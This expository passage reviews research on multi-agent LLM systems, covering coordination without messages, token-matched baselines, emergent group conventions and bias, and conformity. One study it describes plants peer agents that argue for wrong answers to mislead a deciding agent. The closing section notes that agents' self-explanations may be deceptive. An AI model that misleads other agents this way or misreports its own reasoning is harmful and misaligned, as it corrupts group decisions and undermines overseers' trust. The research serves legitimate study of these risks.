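Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for coordination among agents that could not send messages. In each round, every agent proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents then learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. They didn't know what the others had proposed or how many others there were.

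Agents that all behave alike do badly at this task. If ten agents always propose the same number, their sum is always a multiple of ten and can never be 304. If each adds 1 after hearing "too low", the sum jumps by 10. So the agents have to behave differently from one another, which human groups do by taking on different roles.

Riedl ran 600 groups of ten agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In a third of the groups, the agents received only the rules. In another third, each agent also received an invented persona with an occupation and a personality. In the rest, each agent received the rules, a persona and an instruction to "think about what other agents might do".

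To look for synergy, Riedl calculated

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ;*V*ₜ₊₁) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ;*V*ₜ₊₁),

where *V* is the group's error (the sum minus the target) and *X*ₖ is how far agent *k*'s proposal is from an equal share of the target. A positive *S* means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate proposals do when their contributions are added up. Another test used partial information decomposition to find the synergy in what two agents' proposals reveal about their next ones. Riedl compared the scores with those from scrambled records. In some of these, each agent's proposals were shifted in time, so that the agent behaved as before but no longer in step with the others.

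Riedl pooled the groups and found synergy with both tests under all three sets of instructions. The evidence from single groups is weak, since only about 3.5% of them passed the test based on *S* at the 5% significance level, no more than expected by chance.

The instruction to consider other agents changed how the groups coordinated. The combined proposals of three agents helped to predict the group's next error only when the agents had this instruction. With it, the agents also differed from one another more consistently. But the proposals of three agents predicted the error no better than those of the most predictive pair among them, and Riedl suggests that each agent was adjusting to the shared feedback instead of to particular partners.

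The instruction did not significantly change how often the GPT-4.1 groups found the number, although Riedl reports higher success rates with the added prompts for some other models. Synergy alone did not predict success, but groups did better when they had both synergy and redundancy, which Riedl interprets as agents playing different parts toward the same goal.

A lone agent could easily solve this task by halving the remaining range after each answer, which would find any number from 1 to 1,023 within ten guesses. The task is hard only because ten agents have to make each guess together. Riedl does not claim that a team beats one agent here, and in preliminary runs each extra member cut the odds of success by about 8%. The experiment is evidence that agents can coordinate without messages.

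### Charging a group for its tokens

A team of agents usually does more computing than the single agent it is compared with. He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, correct for this by counting *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. If a group uses as many tokens as *n* agents working separately, they compare it with *n* separate agents. The group can then beat one agent, the majority vote of *n* agents, or their *pass@n*, which is the probability that at least one of the *n* is right:

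pass@*n* = 1 − average of (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Here *p* is the probability that an agent answers a particular question correctly, and the average is over all the questions.

For the five scouts, pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, although their majority is right only 68% of the time. Pass@*n* is higher because it counts a success whenever at least one answer is right, even if nobody can tell which. No method of choosing among independent answers can therefore beat it, even with a perfect judge. A group that does beat it must owe some of its correct answers to interaction.

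The formula also shows why copies add so little. Suppose agents are right half the time on average. If each agent has an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly, pass@4 is 94%. If all the agents answer the same half of the questions correctly and always fail on the rest, pass@4 is 50%, the same as for one agent.

### When each agent holds different facts

HiddenBench is a set of 65 group decisions. In each one, the facts that all four agents share point to a wrong option, and the agents can identify the right one only by combining the facts that each holds privately. He and colleagues gave these tasks to groups of Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model.

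| What the agents exchanged | Group accuracy | Tokens, in single agents | pass@*n* for those tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 37% | 8.6 | 70% |
| Answers and reasons, two rounds | 69% | 8.8 | 70% |
| The same for three rounds, with a hint that facts differ | 84% | 11.1 | 73% |
| All facts, attached to a shared record | 88% | 7.9 | 69% |
| Only their own private facts | 96% | 6.2 | 65% |

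When agents debated, they often passed on conclusions drawn from incomplete facts, and the agents that read these conclusions adopted them. Agents that forwarded only facts did much better and used fewer tokens.

The forwarding group beat pass@*n* by 31 percentage points, which is clear evidence that interaction helped. But a single agent given all the facts and the same number of tokens was right 94% of the time. Forwarding therefore recovered what the group lost when the facts were divided up, and added little more. Any member that has received all the facts can work out the answer alone. The group itself mostly contributes communication, which Horsman and colleagues count as the simplest kind of computation.

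Groups can do more when a task is too large for one member. In the DocSweep test, the answer is spread over more documents than one agent can read. When three agents divided the documents among themselves and a fourth combined their findings, the group was right 93% of the time, against a pass@*n* of about 17%. Agents that had to organise themselves opened many of the same documents and were right only 20% of the time. A *Temnothorax* colony has a similar advantage when it compares eight nests without any ant visiting them all. However, one agent that read the documents in stages and kept notes might also succeed, and comparing the group with separate agents doesn't test that.

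He and colleagues also let each agent on HiddenBench choose between reading one message and giving its turn to another agent. In about a third of runs, one agent collected enough turns to read everything. Allowing these transfers raised accuracy from 50% to 68%, but the groups used as many tokens as 21 separate agents, about two thirds of them on coordination, and did not beat pass@*n*. The agents organised themselves, but the one that read everything then answered much as a single agent with all the facts would. Only Qwen3.8-27B often produced an agent that read everything, and four of the other five models never did.

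### When every agent sees the same question

The strongest evidence against teams comes from the same study. He and colleagues tested three established methods, in which agents debated, shared a message board, or worked under a coordinator that delegated subtasks. The six benchmarks ranged from science questions to software repairs, and every agent had the full question. None of the methods beat a majority vote of separate agents using the same number of tokens. The researchers attribute this to messages mostly repeating what their readers already know.

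On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, groups of four Qwen3.8-27B agents showed no clear advantage over one agent. They were right 91% of the time with a message board and 90% with debate, while using more than four times as many tokens as a single agent. But pass@*n* was about 95%, which left little room for improvement, so these results don't prove that the groups were no better. The models were also fairly small, and larger ones might make better use of discussion.

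One method, in which a larger model reviewed smaller models' answers and chose among them, did beat the vote on all four benchmarks where the team tried it. But choosing among answers cannot beat pass@*n*, and the ability to review them came from a more capable member of the group.

### Groups that train on their own work

He and colleagues also trained groups on their own output. Four copies of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted a set of tasks, and an automatic check accepted some of their work. The researchers trained the model on the accepted work and released the result as a new generation if it beat the previous one on fresh tasks.

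On PlanBench, where the agents plan how to restack blocks, the group's success rate rose from 61% to 95% over four generations. The success rate of a single agent's final plan also rose, from 42% to 77%. In the last generation, at least one of the four agents had a valid plan in 95% of cases, the same as the group's success rate. The group had become very good at choosing a valid plan when a member had one, but it did not go beyond its members' plans. Some of the improvement may come from shorter reasoning, because fewer attempts reached the length limit.

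On a larger set of tasks like those in HiddenBench, accuracy rose from 51% to 89% over five generations. This is the only one of the three benchmarks on which He and colleagues compared every generation with separate agents using the same number of tokens. The untrained group scored 15 points below pass@*n*, and the fifth generation scored 23 points above it while using little more than half as many tokens. A single agent stayed below 18% throughout, so the improvement was in how the agents pooled their facts. The accuracy figures may be somewhat high because the team had used the same tasks to choose between candidate models.

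Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The untrained agents scored zero in every game, and six generations of training raised their score to about 4.5 out of 25. A version that kept training on games from one fixed generation reached 2.9. The last two gains were about 0.1 points each, not much larger than their standard errors. Some early candidates had also lost fewer lives simply by playing fewer cards. The agents improved as a team, but comparing them with earlier teams can't show how much of the improvement came from the group and how much from each player.

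### Conventions that no agent chose

In all these tasks, somebody had decided what a good answer was, but groups of agents can also produce results that nobody asked for. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied agents that had to settle on one of two words in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two agents meet at random, and each names a word. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and knows nothing about the rest of the group.

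An agent that remembers at most five meetings has only 1,365 possible memory states. Flint and colleagues measured how likely each model was to choose either word in every state and stored the probabilities, which gave them a more complete description of the model than any biologist has of an ant. They could then simulate very large groups without running the model again, and the simulations closely matched direct runs.

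A group's preference often differed from its members' initial preference. In groups of 24, interaction could strengthen or reverse an initial preference, or create one among neutral agents. Agents based on four different models had nearly identical initial tendencies when choosing between "her" and "his", but groups tended to settle on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two. Agents based on Meta's Llama initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

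The size of the group matters because small tendencies accumulate. Suppose half the agents in a group favour word A and half favour B. Whenever two agents disagree, one of them switches, and 60% of the time it switches to A. The chance that the whole group ends up with A is then

1/(1 + (2/3)^(*N*/2)),

where *N* is the number of agents. That is 60% for two agents, 88% for ten and 99% for 24. The five scouts that copy one another at random have no such tendency, so a larger group of them starting from an even split would still be equally likely to choose either site.

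Flint and colleagues found the same kind of growth in their simulations. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% to 72%, then 98%, then 100% as the groups grew. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents for one combination of model and words to about 10,000 for another.

These groups reach a stable agreement that earns their members points. But a large group that starts without memories settles on the same word every time, whatever its members say first. Its final word therefore contains no information about their first choices, unlike the result of a majority vote. A small group's final word contains more of that information because an early lead can decide the outcome.

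### When an agent follows its peers

Messages from other agents can also make a capable agent less accurate. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent answer questions after reading the opinions of five others. The experimenters secretly told some of the five to argue for a particular wrong answer. One set of questions tests for racial and ethnic bias, using some passages that state the answer and others that leave it open, so that the correct response is "unknown". The table shows how often the deciding agent was right when it used GPT-4o or o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering.

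| Misleading peers, out of five | GPT-4o, answer left open | GPT-4o, answer stated | o4-mini, answer left open | o4-mini, answer stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 99% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 88% | 79% | 67% | 88% |
| 4 | 47% | 60% | 55% | 83% |
| 5 | 24% | 52% | 28% | 72% |

When three of its peers argued for the same wrong answer, GPT-4o, as the deciding agent, was still right 79% to 88% of the time. It would always have been wrong if it had simply adopted its peers' majority opinion, so it must have used something besides the count, such as the passage itself.

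Both the number of peers and how they argued mattered. When the passage stated the answer, a single misleading peer that wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B by about ten percentage points. Peers that used a larger model misled a smaller one more easily.

Ko and colleagues describe these effects as conformity, but the instructions they gave the deciding agent partly explain the results. They told it to answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", so an agent that weighted those responses heavily was following instructions. Deferring to three peers who agree is also sensible if they are honest and independent. Five honest peers raised GPT-4o's accuracy on science and mathematics questions from 47% to 54%, though this required five extra answers.

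### Why testing each agent is not enough

GPT-4o answered 98% of the open-ended bias questions correctly on its own, but 24% with five misleading peers. An ordinary test of a single agent would have produced only the higher figure, because it would not have included the messages that caused the failures.

Flint and colleagues' neutral agents passed a similar test. They showed no preference between two words when their memories were empty, but the group's choice depended on how they behaved in other memory states. Predicting a group's behavior therefore requires knowing how many members it has, who meets whom, and how members respond to the situations the group creates.

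Testing each agent more thoroughly can provide part of this. Flint and colleagues measured an agent's behaviour in all 1,365 memory states and used the results to predict what groups would do. They could test every state because the agents could exchange only two words. Agents that write free text to each other can create far more situations than anyone could test.

### Are communities of programs unpredictable?

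David Wolpert, who proposed the emulation condition with Korbel, has argued that nobody can predict the behaviour of a web-based ecology of AI systems, even in theory. Millhouse and colleagues report that he made this argument at the Santa Fe Institute's 2021 workshop, where he also predicted that superhuman intelligence would probably arise in such an ecology. Each program in it is *Turing complete*, meaning that it could run any algorithm if it had enough memory, and Wolpert concluded that the behaviour of the whole community is formally uncomputable.

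The relevant mathematical idea is undecidability. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) calls a property of an agent and its surroundings decidable if some algorithm can take a description of them and determine, in finite time, whether the property will ever hold. Suppose a program could determine, for every group of agents, whether any agent will ever send the word *done*. A programmer could then build a group that runs this program on the group's own description, sends *done* if the answer is no, and never sends it otherwise. Either answer would be wrong, so no program can do this for every group.

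This rules out a single prediction method that works for every group and has no time limit, but it doesn't rule out predicting a particular group. For example, running a copy of a group of programs for 100 rounds shows whether the group will send "done" within 100 rounds. If the group's total memory is fixed and nothing in it is random, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so a long enough run would answer even a question about what it will ever do. If chance is involved, the prediction is a probability.

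The argument also applies equally to a single program on a laptop with unlimited memory, and people predict what laptops will do all the time. When Melanie Mitchell asked whether communities of AI systems differ from communities of people, Wolpert conceded that they don't differ in kind.

Flint and colleagues' groups show how prediction can work in practice. A group of 24 agents with 1,365 memory states each has about 10⁷⁵ possible states, far too many to examine. But the agents are identical and meet at random, much like those in a population protocol, so it is enough to know what share of them is in each memory state. If *x*ₖ is the share in state *k*, then in a very large group

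d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*),

where *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. The sum covers all pairs of states. These 1,365 equations predict which word a large group will settle on. They also correctly identify the few cases in which large groups of Llama agents never settle.

A more practical worry is *computational irreducibility*. A process is irreducible if predicting it takes about as much computing as running it. If a group of agents were irreducible, there would be no shortcut like these equations, and a developer could only run copies of the group in advance. Even that would fail if the real group later received messages from users or markets that the copies had not seen. A prediction could also arrive too late to be useful, even if the event was computable. Wolpert warned that AI systems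 could act much faster than people, and mentioned the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

### What researchers propose to measure

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, complain that developers improve groups of agents largely by trial and error. They propose that researchers report a *collaboration gain*,

Γ = Φ_M/Φ_S,

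where Φ_M is the group's performance and Φ_S is the best that one agent can achieve with the same total resources. If a change to the group improves its performance, researchers would then check whether Γ is reliably above 1. Only then would they credit the improvement to collaboration. Fan and colleagues also want a catalogue of the things worth changing, from how a group is organised to what its messages contain.

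The value of Γ depends heavily on what information the single agent is given. On HiddenBench, the agents that forwarded their private facts would have a Γ of about 1.02 compared with one agent that had all the facts. If Φ_S were instead the pass@*n* of agents that each had only some of the facts, Γ would be 1.48. Because Γ is a ratio, it can also understate gains when scores are high. Raising a score from 90% to 99% gives a Γ of only 1.1, although it removes nine tenths of the errors. Fan and colleagues allow other ways of comparing the two scores.

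A high Γ would show that collaboration helped, but not what the group had computed or how. Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026), in *Conversable Complexity*, are more concerned with that. They work in artificial life, a field that studies lifelike behaviour in artificial systems, and argue that groups of agents are unusual in being both complex and open to inspection. They list six kinds of evidence about an agent:

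- how its outputs vary with its inputs;
- which inputs or internal parts are responsible for an output;
- which concepts its internal activity represents;
- which internal circuits carry out a computation;
- what it writes while working, or replies when someone questions it;
- what traces it leaves in shared files and other parts of its surroundings.

The last two are especially useful for groups. Agents often keep their memories and instructions in text files, so an experimenter can edit a file, run the group again and see whether its behaviour changes.

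Najarro and colleagues caution that an agent's account of its own reasoning may be incomplete or deceptive, and recommend checking it against other evidence. For example, one of Ko and colleagues' deciding agents gave a wrong answer after reading three misleading opinions and two honest ones, and said it had followed the majority. An experimenter could test that explanation by replacing one misleading opinion with an honest one and running the agent again. If the agent was following the majority, its answer should change.
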